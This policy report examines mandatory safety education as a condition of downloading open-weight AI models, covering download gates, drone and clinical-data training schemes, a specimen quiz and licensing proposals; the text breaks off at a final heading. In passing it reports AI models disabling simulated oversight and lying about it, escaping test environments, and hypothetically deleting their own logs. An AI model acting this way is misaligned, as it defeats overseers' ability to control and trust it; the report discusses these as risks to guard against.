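# Mandatory safety education as a condition of releasing AI models

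## Open-weight models and the download gates that already exist

Mandatory safety education as a condition of release would let people download an AI model only after learning about its known risks. The requirement could be as weak as clicking a button under a warning or as strict as passing a test. Proponents worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. Few people have proposed a requirement of exactly this kind, and no country appears to have enacted one. But some developers already use download gates, which are steps that users must complete before they can get a model's files, and any education requirement would probably build on these.

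### What a download hands over

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on computers it controls or rents, and users send in requests and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers don't release the training data and code. The main place to get them is Hugging Face, a model host (a platform that stores models for download) with more than two million models (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025).

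Someone who has the weights can study the model, run it on their own or a rented machine, pass it on, and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes large benefits from this. People can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and they can keep sensitive data on their own devices. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

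A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Hugging Face can delete the model's page, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it somewhere else. A company that runs a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Monitoring is also harder, because a copy running on someone else's computer need not send the developer any record of what it does. The download is therefore nearly the last time a developer or host can ask anything of the user, apart from licence terms that someone would have to enforce.

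How much this matters depends on what the downloadable models can do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The gap has since looked smaller on general benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model in early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If these lags hold, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available for download within a year.

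### Loss of control and three sources of harm

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They exclude ordinary misbehaviour, such as a chatbot threatening a user. They also set aside the gradual loss of control that happens when people rely on AI for too many decisions. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them in time.

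This would require three things. The system would need the ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it. It would need a propensity to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because somebody directed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions. It would also need a setting that gave it the opportunity. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of this kind, since the relevant abilities had appeared only in rudimentary forms in laboratories. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked outside organisations, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. These incidents happened outside the laboratory,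 though they fell well short of the sustained evasion in the definition.

Whoever downloads an open-weight model chooses the setting it runs in. Bengio and colleagues define the setting by how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to cause a loss of control, but an agent (a model that acts through software tools) with access to cloud computing might be able to start new machines and copy itself onto them. The downloader can also change the model's propensities by fine-tuning it. What downloaders know about loss of control could therefore plausibly affect how likely it is, which is the argument for educating them.

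It matters, though, why a given user would do something dangerous.

Some users do not know the risk, and a download gate could provide that information. For example, a small firm might give an agent its cloud password and permission to spend money without knowing that models in laboratory tests have switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it.

Other users know the risk but do not care, or care more about a deadline. Bengio and colleagues point out that organisations deploying AI may face pressure to reduce safeguards, such as limits on an agent's permissions, when these are expensive or slow work down. Such a firm already has the information, so a course would help only if it changed the firm's priorities or left a record that made the consequences of carelessness worse for the firm later.

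Some users intend harm and may want to remove a model's refusals so they can use it to commit crimes. A few might direct a system to escape human control, out of malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, or attachment to the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and they worry mainly about the highly motivated ones. Such users can read a warning, tick the box and proceed anyway.

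It is hard to say how downloaders divide among these groups, and the value of a gate depends heavily on the answer.

### How a gated model works

Models on Hugging Face have no gate by default. *Gated models*, the company's guide to the feature, explains that a model's author must turn on access requests in the model's settings. Anyone who wants the files must then agree to share their username and email address with the author. A common use of gating is to give people early access to a research model before its wider release.

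The author can add a message above the form and extra fields, such as a line of text, a checkbox, a date, a country or a menu of options. The sample form in the guide asks for the user's company, country and purpose, and includes a checkbox promising non-commercial use only. That checkbox is an attestation, a declaration about oneself or a promise about one's conduct that usually nobody checks. The platform can do some checks on location itself. An author whose licence rules out distribution in the European Union can block users there, whom the system identifies by IP address.

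To request access, a user logs in, opens the model's page in a browser, provides any information the form asks for and clicks to agree. Under automatic approval, which is the default, the files are available at once. Under manual approval, the author must first accept the request, and a rejected user cannot ask again. Users can request access only in a browser, but a script can then download the files with an access token, so a user may see the author's message only once.

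The model's author gets a list of everyone who has requested access, with names, email addresses and dates, and can withdraw a user's access at any time. A user who loses access can no longer open the page but keeps any files already saved.

Two details of these gates would matter a good deal for safety education. First, access goes to individual users, never to whole organisations. If one engineer at a company completes the form and puts the model on a company server, colleagues can use that copy without having seen the text. Second, Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes how organisations with a paid subscription can group their models so that one request gives a user access to all of them, including models added later. A user could therefore agree to a statement of risks before the riskiest model in the group existed.

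An author who chooses manual approval on Hugging Face can have a script accept requests once users meet conditions on another website. Meta first released Llama 2 this way, and Hugging Face also suggests the method for authors who want payment first. An author could presumably use it to withhold a model until the user had completed a course or passed a test, without Hugging Face having to build anything.

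Meta's Llama models are the best-known example of a download gate. Visitors to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the Hugging Face page for one of the smaller models, first read that they must share contact information to get access, and that Meta will handle it under its privacy policy. Below that are the full licence and the acceptable use policy. The request form on Meta's own site, *Request Access to Llama Models*, has fields for legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. According to Meta's instructions page, *Hugging Face*, a review of the user's information can take up to a few days after the user accepts the licence on Hugging Face, and approval comes by email.

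The download process involves a fair amount of friction, but almost none of it has to do with understanding risk. The licence covers ownership, attribution and liability. It requires people who redistribute the model to display "Built with Llama", and companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. It also makes users assume any risks of using the model, but does not describe them. The acceptable use policy is a list of use restrictions, which are licence terms that forbid particular uses. It covers weapons, malware, fraud, the operation of critical infrastructure and much else.

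This text does not mention loss of control. The nearest thing to safety education is a requirement to tell end users about "any known dangers of your AI system", but developers would have to learn about those dangers elsewhere. Further down the page, Meta describes its approach to safety, but only in a notice that requires no response.

### How common gates are

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the platform's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day so that automated downloads would not dominate the figures. To study gating, they took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, a sample of 2,875 different models that accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Paid annotators recorded whether each model had a gate.

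In 2025, 2.4 percent of downloads were of models that required users to accept conditions, and another 1.2 percent were of models that also required personal information, for a total of about 3.6 percent. Longpre and colleagues describe gating as on the rise, and it was more common in 2025 than over the whole period before it, but it did not rise steadily from year to year. The share of downloads that required only accepting conditions was zero up to 2022, 1.0 percent in 2023 and 3.3 percent in 2024, before falling to 2.4 percent in 2025.

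These are shares of downloads, so they do not show what fraction of authors use gates, and they leave out the many less popular models, where practice could be different. The split between the two categories also looks less reliable than the total. The annotators chose between a label for sharing a username and email address and a label for any other agreement or information, and neither matches the published categories neatly. Some of the 2.4 percent may come from gates that ask only for contact details. Old software also keeps downloading models from before 2023 automatically, with no meaningful use, so a gated share based on raw downloads would understate how often people meet a gate when they choose a current model.

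Even allowing generously for all this, gates are rare. A rule requiring one on every model would add a gate to about 96% of downloads among the most popular models. It would also have to deal with repackagers, who convert or compress a model and upload the result as a new copy, which has no gate unless they turn one on.

### Government testing leaves open models out

The United States government has not asked model developers to do more than they choose to. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting out a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. At a closed meeting on August 4, White House officials told leading American AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost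 ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check the exact terms.

The exemption was a defeat for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Some officials in Washington have considered restricting open-weight models, despite objections from much of the technology industry. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wants to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Including open-weight models in the programme would not by itself have required the people who download them to learn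 anything, because the voluntary reviews take place before release and fall on the companies that build the models.

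## What a safety-education requirement could ask for

A safety-education requirement could range from a paragraph of text that the person downloading the model can scroll past to a review by someone who checks that person's identity. Drone pilots and medical researchers in the United States already have to complete similar training, and their experience shows what a requirement for AI models might involve.

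### Five levels of requirement

| Level | What the user does | What the host records | Time | What the host can show afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees risk information and need not respond | Nothing about who read it | Seconds | The text was on the page on a given date |
| Acknowledgement | Clicks to confirm having seen or understood the text | Account, date and, ideally, the exact wording | Seconds | Someone using the account clicked |
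| Attestation | Declares a fact or makes a promise | The declaration | A minute or two | The user made the statement, true or not |
| Tested course | Studies material and answers questions correctly | Result and date, possibly every answer | Minutes to several hours | Someone using the account found the right answers |
| Verified access | Submits proof of identity, credentials or purpose, then waits | The proof and the reviewer's decision | Days to weeks | Someone checked certain facts before granting access |

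The times for tested courses and verified access are based mostly on existing schemes, and the others are rough estimates.

The value of an acknowledgement depends on the host's record of what the user acknowledged. An author who rewrote the risk text every few months would need to keep each old version as well as Hugging Face's list of users. Otherwise, nobody could later tell which risks a particular user had said they understood.

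An attestation is mostly about the user. Someone might declare that they work at a university, or promise to log everything an agent does. Making the promise could teach them that logs matter, but the main effect of an attestation is that others can hold the user accountable for a false declaration or a broken promise.

Only a course with a test produces evidence of what the user knows, and that evidence is fairly weak because the user may have guessed, copied the answers from a forum or asked an AI system to take the test.

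Verified access gives the strongest proof, but it doesn't have to involve any education. A reviewer could confirm a researcher's identity and employer without finding out whether the researcher had heard of loss of control, which is roughly how Meta reviews Llama applicants. A scheme meant to establish identity and safety knowledge would have to check knowledge as well.

### The drone pilots' test

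The closest thing to a light course with a test is The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST), for people who fly drones for fun in the United States. "UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft system. In 2018 Congress let these pilots fly without a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if they met certain conditions. One condition, in the U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*, is that pilots pass a test of safety knowledge and FAA rules and show proof to the FAA or the police on request. Congress gave the FAA 180 days to develop the test, but it went online in June 2021, more than two and a half years after the law passed.

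The FAA writes the test's content, and 16 approved administrators, including the Boy Scouts of America and several colleges, offer the test online for free. The Pilot Institute's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* has short lessons on topics such as permission to enter controlled airspace, pre-flight checks and keeping the drone in sight. Each group of lessons ends in a quiz, and the pilot must score 100 percent on all four quizzes to get the certificate.

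According to the FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*, pilots can correct every wrong answer before the administrator issues the certificate, so anyone who keeps trying will eventually pass with a perfect score. A reviewer for the news site DroneDJ (2021), who took the test in its first month, remembered about 23 multiple-choice questions, got one wrong, and corrected it. Allowing corrections seems sensible if the aim is to teach people rather than exclude them, because a pilot who gets a rule wrong has to find out the right answer. But it also makes the certificate weak evidence of what the pilot knew beforehand or will remember later.

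The test takes pilots little time. Know Before You Fly's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* lists the time as 30 minutes or less, while DroneDJ suggested allowing 30 to 45 minutes.

The administrators also keep very little information. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST) Completion Certificate* (2026) has spaces for a name and an authentication token, and shows the issuer and date. Administrators do not keep a record of the certificate, so a pilot who loses it must take the test again. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, one of the administrators, deletes the pilot's personal information after issuing the certificate. This protects privacy, but it means that only pilots can prove they passed.

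It is unclear how many pilots comply. In March 2022, nine months after the launch, DroneXL (2022) reported FAA counts of 220,891 certificates and 529,820 recreational registrations. Even if each certificate belonged to a different registered pilot, about 58 percent of registered pilots would have had no certificate, though some of them may have stopped flying.

The later figures look much better but are hard to interpret. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 1,226,168 certificates and only 371,334 recreational registrations. Certificates never expire and registrations do, so the two counts diverge regardless of what pilots do. People with very light drones need the test but not a registration, and someone who loses a certificate and retakes the test may be counted twice. The FAA also reports more than 1.66 million recreational registrations since 2015, but many of those pilots will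 have stopped flying before the test existed. The FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024* covers flights and aircraft in detail but doesn't include the share of pilots who have passed.

One likely reason for the slow start is that a drone flies whether or not its operator has a certificate. Brendan Schulman, who used to work for the drone maker DJI, told DroneXL that about 90 percent of drone operators would probably have complied if DJI had been able to build the test into its products. That figure is a guess, and he gave it while criticising the government's treatment of DJI. Still, people do seem more likely to take a test when they cannot use the product until they pass, and a download gate would impose that condition from the start.

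A pilot who has not passed cannot use the exception and must follow the general rules for drones. The FAA's (2026) summary of enforcement in 2025 describes fines and licence suspensions for unsafe and unauthorised flights, such as those near major sporting events. Officials probably discover a missing certificate mainly when they already have another reason to question the pilot.

### Research training before clinical data

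PhysioNet, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) help run, requires much more. It hosts medical data, including MIMIC, a family of hospital-record databases with patients' identifying details removed. According to MIT, the main steps for using them are training in human-subjects research, becoming a credentialed user, and signing a data use agreement.

The training comes from an outside provider, the CITI Program. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* tell applicants to register as MIT affiliates, which avoids the extra fees for independent learners, and to complete modules called "Data or Specimens Only Research" and "Conflicts of Interest". An assignment for a machine learning course at MIT (2025) warned students that the data research course involves several hours of videos and quizzes. PhysioNet asks applicants to upload the full training report rather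 than the certificate.

Next, someone at PhysioNet reviews the application, which is the slow part. Applicants name a reference, whom PhysioNet contacts, and should use an institutional email address. In April 2022 PhysioNet (2022) warned of delays of up to 45 days because of a high volume of applications. PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) announced significant delays again in June 2026 because of staffing changes in the research group. A host that promised to review every download of a popular AI model would need far more staff than PhysioNet has.

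In the PhysioNet agreement, the user states that they have completed the training and are submitting proof. They also promise not to try to identify patients, not to share access with anyone, to keep the data secure, and to report anything that might reveal a patient's identity. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue.

PhysioNet withholds credentialed data until people meet its conditions, so as long as the checks work, everyone who downloads the data directly from the site has met them. It is much harder to see what people do with the data afterwards. In September 2025, PhysioNet responded to inquiries about using its restricted data with AI services in a notice titled *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*. It said that the agreement forbids sending the data to third parties, including through an API (a connection that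 lets one program use another company's service). It also said that researchers were responsible for complying and that it could not verify what outside services do with data. The notice contains no estimate of how many people had broken the rule.

### A training certificate on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has already published a template that borrows PhysioNet's training condition. Hugging Face's *My-Gated-Model* is an empty model page that shows authors what a gate can look like. Its message says that users must hold a valid certification in CITI's "Data or Specimens Only Research" course, and the form asks for the following:

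- CITI verification web address (free text)
- Affiliation (free text)
- Country (country selector)
- A specific date (date picker)
- Intended use (research, education or other)
- Agreement to non-commercial use and the licence terms (checkbox)

The button reads "Acknowledge license and request access".

On its own, the form only records a user's claim to have completed the training. The web address goes into an ordinary text field, so under automatic approval a user could presumably type anything and get the files. If the author approves requests manually and opens each link, the form provides a modest kind of verified access.

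At least one dataset on Hugging Face has a similar gate. Users must have a verified CITI certificate and provide a link as proof, and the page refers them to PhysioNet's instructions. They must also agree not to use "the model" in experiments that harm people, even though the page offers a dataset, not a model. The author may have copied the wording from elsewhere. Small errors like this would probably be common if many developers wrote their own safety text.

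A gate for AI risk could use the same form with a different course. Finding a course provider that both hosts and developers trust would be harder.

### Choices that cut across the levels

Policymakers could put the duty on the developer, the host or the user. The drone rule applies to the user and covers every pilot, whatever drone they fly, but it depends on officials asking for proof. Developers know the most about their own models but can't control copies that other people upload elsewhere. A host can apply one rule to every copy on its site and refuse to hand over the files.

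Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang wrote *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, following a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. They give developers the main responsibility for guidance on safe use, give people who adapt models a secondary role, and suggest that hosts could make the guidance more visible. A gate could divide the work the same way, with the developer supplying the facts and the host making sure that users go through them. They also warn that reviewing models before upload could make a host more like a publisher than a neutral platform. Checking that a gate is switched on would be a much smaller job than reviewing the model.

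The next choice is which models the requirement should cover. Very few of those on Hugging Face could plausibly contribute to a loss of control. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to apply before release, but it can miss a small model that is unusually capable. Measured capability is closer to the concern, but it requires tests that people agree on. Autonomy, or how well a model acts over long periods without supervision, is closer still, but it changes when a user connects the model to new tools. Srikumar and colleagues cite earlier Partnership on AI guidance that uses both capability and computing power. That guidance recommends initially restricting access to models that can learn by themselves beyond the abilities of current AI, or that can act directly in the world. For a course about loss of control, the best trigger is probably an autonomy test that the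 developer runs with common agent tools attached.

Someone also has to write the material and keep it up to date. PhysioNet relies on an outside provider. The FAA writes the drone test in consultation with manufacturers and model aircraft groups. The original law only required it to develop a test, and in 2024 Congress added a duty to maintain and update it. AI material would go out of date much faster. A course written in February 2026 would have needed a new paragraph by August to cover the models that had escaped their test environments. A developer writing about its own model would also be tempted to play down the risks, which is a reason to have an outside body approve the text.

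Drone certificates last for life, but CITI training can expire, and MIT told students in its assignment to check the date on theirs. Expiry would restrict users of AI models less, because they would keep the files they already had and could be blocked only from their next download. A host could instead ask returning users to read what has changed since their last visit. This would take a minute or two, and users would learn of new evidence sooner than if they retrained on a fixed date.

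PhysioNet's conditions also apply to products made from its data. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) describes an AI model fine-tuned on the hospital records. Under its terms, only PhysioNet distributes the model's weights, and anyone who redistributes them must keep the licence and the access control, so they can't be posted openly on Hugging Face. The training scripts contain no patient text, so anyone can reuse them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) does the same for a benchmark, sharing the code and scores openly but restricting files derived from patient data. A model licence could likewise require repackagers to turn on the original gate for each new copy. But PhysioNet deals with trained researchers whose institutions care about patient privacy, and anonymous repackagers may be less careful.

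A training requirement can be compatible with automated downloads. In November 2026 PhysioNet released a tool that downloads data from the command line. The user approves a short code in a browser once, and later downloads use that account. Scheduled jobs can use an access token, and the tool can show users whether they still need to finish training or sign an agreement. Old scripts that download models without a login would stop working when the requirement took effect, but policymakers could avoid this by applying it only to new models.

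When a whole company will share the files, one named person could pass the test and take responsibility for telling the others. A drone pilot quoted by DroneXL suggested a similar arrangement for drones, in which a company could hold a corporate certificate as long as its head of drone operations was qualified.

The simplest penalty is to withhold the model from users who do not complete the gate. Penalties after the download are weaker because the user keeps the files. A developer can sue a user who breaks the licence, though Srikumar and colleagues note that typically only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce one. A law could instead impose fines on hosts that omit the gate, and an inspector could check for the gate by trying to download a model.

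### A specimen gate for an agentic model

Suppose a developer is about to release an open-weight model that can write code, browse the web and manage cloud accounts, and that works unsupervised for hours in the developer's own tests. The gate below is a course with a test, and should take about five minutes. It is invented, but its risk statements draw on published findings.

The user first reads four statements:

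1. Further training can weaken or remove this model's safeguards, including its refusals.
2. In laboratory tests, some AI models have switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it.
3. Some models from other developers have escaped secure testing environments and hacked outside organisations.
4. If you run this model on your own computer, nobody else may be monitoring it, and the developer cannot recall or repair your copy.

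The statement about safeguards and the point about monitoring draw on Srikumar and colleagues. The laboratory finding comes from Bengio and colleagues, and The Straits Times reported the escapes in August 2026. Since the laboratory tests and the escapes involved other models, honest safety education would also include what the developer found when it ran similar tests on the model being released.

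The user then answers two questions. Both describe a decision, because someone can repeat a warning without knowing what to do about it.

**Question 1.** You want the model to shut down unused cloud machines overnight. It asks for administrator access to the whole account. What should you do?

- A. Agree, because the developer tested the model before release.
- B. Agree, but tell the model to report everything it does.
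- C. Let it shut down those machines only, and keep logs that it cannot change.

**Question 2.** You train the model further on your company's customer emails, which contain nothing harmful. Which of the developer's safety results can you still rely on?

- A. All of them, because the new data was harmless.
- B. Only the results on refusals.
- C. None of them, until you have tested the new version.

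The right answer to both questions is C, though a real test would shuffle the options. In the cloud question, B sounds careful but relies on the model's own account of what it did, and models have given false accounts in tests. A user who chose B would see this explanation and could correct the answer, as in the drone test.

The host would keep a record like this one:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
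| Account and email | jlee, j.lee@example.com |
| Organisation and responsible person | Example Logistics, J. Lee |
| Model version | 1.0, with a code that identifies the exact files |
| Risk text version | 3, dated 1 December 2026 |
| First answers | B, C |
| Final answers | C, C |
| Completed | 5 December 2026, 14:10 |
| Next review | When the risk text changes |

First answers are worth recording even though they don't affect access. If nearly everyone gets both questions right the first time, the test is either too easy or covers what people already know. If half of them choose B on the cloud question, the developer learns something about how people intend to run the model and could change the default settings as well as the text. The host could publish these totals without naming anyone.

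After an accident, the record would show that someone using Lee's account had seen version 3 of the text and corrected a mistake about cloud permissions. It could not show that Lee was that person, or that the colleague who later gave the model an administrator password had heard of the test.

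## The case for requiring safety education before download

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for a gate like the specimen above. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It lists "mandatory acknowledgment of safety disclosures, and educational interventions at the point of download" among ways to discourage misuse without relying on the courts. Most other arguments for a gate come from people who wanted something else, such as better documentation or licences for AI users.

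### The last point of contact

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it at any time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

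The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back access after release, so the download is nearly its last chance to reach users. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, makes the same point. Supporters of open models accept it too. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August opposes prohibiting open weights but concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

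Hosts currently have little control over the people who download models. Srikumar and colleagues point out that hosts enforce their policies through user logins, which reach uploaders better than downloaders. Requiring everyone to log in before downloading would narrow this gap. Srikumar and colleagues also suggest that developers could make users agree to a licence before getting access, but they do not extend the idea to education.

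Although the download is the last point of contact, it may not be the best time to teach someone. An engineer who downloads a model to try it out may decide only months later to give it a company password.

### Careless users and thin documentation

Safety education is aimed mainly at users who do not know the risks. Srikumar and colleagues want product-safety policies to address both uninformed use and deliberate misuse. They think deliberate misuse may need public-safety measures such as stronger biosecurity. The case for education is stronger if uninformed users cannot easily learn the risks now.

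The main place to learn about a model's safety is its model card, the descriptive page that accompanies it. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues also complain that many safety sections contain only broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed.

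The study also searched the model cards for safety keywords in 12 categories. Keywords for information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, and keywords for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared in the cards of 256. These counts are probably too high. The keywords for the second category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's capabilities would count. None of the categories is loss of control, so the study doesn't show how often cards mention it.

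Some of the missing information may not exist. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked at leading developers' reports on models released in 2025. The safeguard developers reported most often was curating the training data, which they documented for 6 out of 10 models, in some cases in one to three sentences. They generally did not report how well safeguards survive tampering. Users can't learn from required safety education how easily further training removes a model's safeguards if the developer never measured it.

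Some institutions already expect people to check a model before they download it. The University of Oxford's checklist, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, includes verifying the publisher and confirming that nobody has altered the files. It concerns security and governance more than loss of control, but it shows that at least one large employer thinks its staff need guidance before downloading a model.

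### The safety card

Chae and colleagues want developers to fill in a standard safety card. The template covers:

- which earlier models shaped this one, including models that generated its training data or judged its answers
- how the developer trained it to behave safely, and whether people or another AI system supplied the feedback
- how it responds to harmful requests, including role-play and requests that escalate over several turns
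- how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards
- known failures, and what the developer did not test

Benchmark scores are optional, because Chae and colleagues think users can't interpret a model's scores without knowing where its behaviour came from. The card also includes a warning that its safety findings apply only to that release, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card.

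This would give a gate much better material than most current cards do, but the template has no entry for loss of control. The nearest items are boxes for whether the model can run code or browse the web, and a box to state that nobody evaluated its use as an agent. A developer could complete the card without reporting whether the model had ever tried to evade oversight.

The proposal combines the card with a standard acceptable use policy and a licence, based on the widely used Apache 2.0, that makes the policy binding. Education at the point of download appears only in a reply to critics who doubt that anyone could enforce the proposal. Chae and colleagues do not say how long the instruction should be, whether it should include a test or who should write it.

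They do address the more general objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and impose needless costs. They answer that people who download models are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. That may be true of many of them, but it fits poorly with the case for education, since the most sophisticated users have the least to learn. An education requirement would do the most good for people who can run a model but have not thought much about what it might do, and those people may resemble the consumers who skip privacy notices.

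### A record for courts and later alerts

A gate also creates a record of who saw which warning. Proponents can argue that this would make it easier to hold careless users responsible, though the argument is untested. After an accident, a court would probably want to know whether the firm running the model understood the danger. A firm that had correctly answered a question about administrator access would struggle to claim it didn't, and knowing this in advance might make it more careful.

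*Responsibility follows control* proposes that responsibility for a harm should fall on whoever controlled the choices that led to it. Model developers control training and release, product builders control a system's permissions, and users control deliberate misuse. Such records could help apply this principle by showing what the product builder knew when setting the permissions. They could also help a developer escape blame for a badly made model by pointing out that it had warned everyone. To prevent this, policymakers could specify that a warning does not excuse a developer for problems it could have fixed.

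A recorded click might also make use restrictions easier to enforce. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had notice of them. Asking users to agree would deal with that problem. However, 61.4 percent of the 500 models use permissive open-source licences, which leave little or no room for restrictions on use. For those models, a click could record what a user had read, but the developer would have to change the licence to restrict use.

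The same record could help developers send safety alerts. Suppose a developer discovers, six months after release, that its model sometimes deletes its own logs when it has administrator access. The developer could use the record to email every account that downloaded the affected version, rather than updating the model's page and hoping that people look at it again. Even a developer that tested carefully might need to send an alert, because new training methods can bring out abilities that nobody found before release.

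A public warning about a model may not reach the people already using it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced how models with publicly flagged security vulnerabilities spread into open-source projects. Some of those projects may have adopted the models before they were flagged, and an email alert could help those users. Developers of gated models already have users' email addresses, so alerts would be easy to set up, though they would miss anyone who got the files from a colleague or a repackager.

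### A norm among developers

To write the cloud question in the specimen gate, a developer would have to find out what its model does with administrator access. Some of the benefit of mandatory education might therefore come from developers looking for risks they would otherwise have ignored.

A paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), makes a similar argument about model cards. It argues that documenting protections for children gives developers a natural moment to stop and assess them, and cites earlier research in which filling out a card prompted developers to think more about ethics. But it warns that disclosure works only if release depends on having the protections, and developers can still release models without them. Offenders can also use the disclosures to find the models with the weakest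 protections, the paper notes. Safety education before download would carry the same risk if it told users which safeguards were easiest to remove.

User demand alone is unlikely to create the norm. Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its card covered safety. The developer's identity mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more safety keywords than Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A requirement from the host would apply to all developers, but it could also produce what Chae and colleagues call safetywashing, in which companies meet formal requirements without making anything safer. A short warning that developers could copy from one another would be especially prone to this.

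### The AI driver's licence

*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes mandatory education for people who use advanced AI systems, whether or not they download weights. Users would first need a licence, and companies that offer the systems would have to check that their customers had one. Both users and companies would face penalties for breaking the rules.

To get the licence, a user would study ethics and safety and pass an exam. The proposal's rough estimate for both is five to twelve hours, compared with about half an hour for the drone test. An international body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, would set the syllabus. Independent organisations would teach it and issue the licences. Governments would write the requirement into law and audit the issuers and deployers. The course would be online and cheap, perhaps with an initial government subsidy. One licence would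 cover every advanced system and be permanent by default, although, according to the proposal, fast progress in AI might justify an expiry date.

It defines "advanced" partly by capability, but suggests that policymakers use the high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act as a concrete definition. That category depends largely on what a system is for, such as hiring or medical care. A host usually doesn't know how someone will use a model they download, so the definition would be hard to apply before download.

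The proposal compares four existing schemes: Hugging Face's terms of service, the CITI research course, the British driving licence and the Swiss firearm licence. The firearm comparison supports background checks rather than the safety training it recommends. It reports that Switzerland requires background checks for firearms but not safety training, and that background checks in the United States are associated with a 15 percent drop in homicides. Yet it rejects background checks for AI users because they would be slow, costly and unpopular. Those concerns are reasonable, but safety training is the part of firearm licensing for which the proposal has the least evidence. It cites a 2019 survey in which 84 percent of Americans supported a safety course for first-time gun buyers, but this support doesn't show that such courses work.

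The proposal to license AI users is aimed mainly at malicious use and at organisational risks, such as accidents at companies with poor safety practices. It explicitly excludes existential risks from advanced AI, because licensing users cannot guarantee that the models themselves behave safely. It also discusses the risk that users might switch to foreign systems that require no licence. In Gulf News' *Do we need “licence” to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, Hussam Al Hamadi suggested a looser licence or certificate for chatbot users, intended to reduce misinformation and privacy problems rather than to prevent loss of control.

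A commenter on the driver's licence proposal objected that any licence ultimately rests on the threat of force, and recalled earlier government rules on cryptography, which covered only exports. The commenter also expected the exam to test obedience to whatever rules a committee and its lobbyists had written, and thought companies would use licensing to keep out competitors. The commenter thought giving control to an international body would be worse, because China and Russia would get a vote on what software people could have.

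A download gate avoids some of these problems because it doesn't punish people for using a model without a certificate, and either a national regulator or the hosts themselves could run it. But the concern about who writes the exam applies just as much, since a regulator that controlled the questions could make them longer and harder until small developers gave up on open releases.

### Between a ban and nothing

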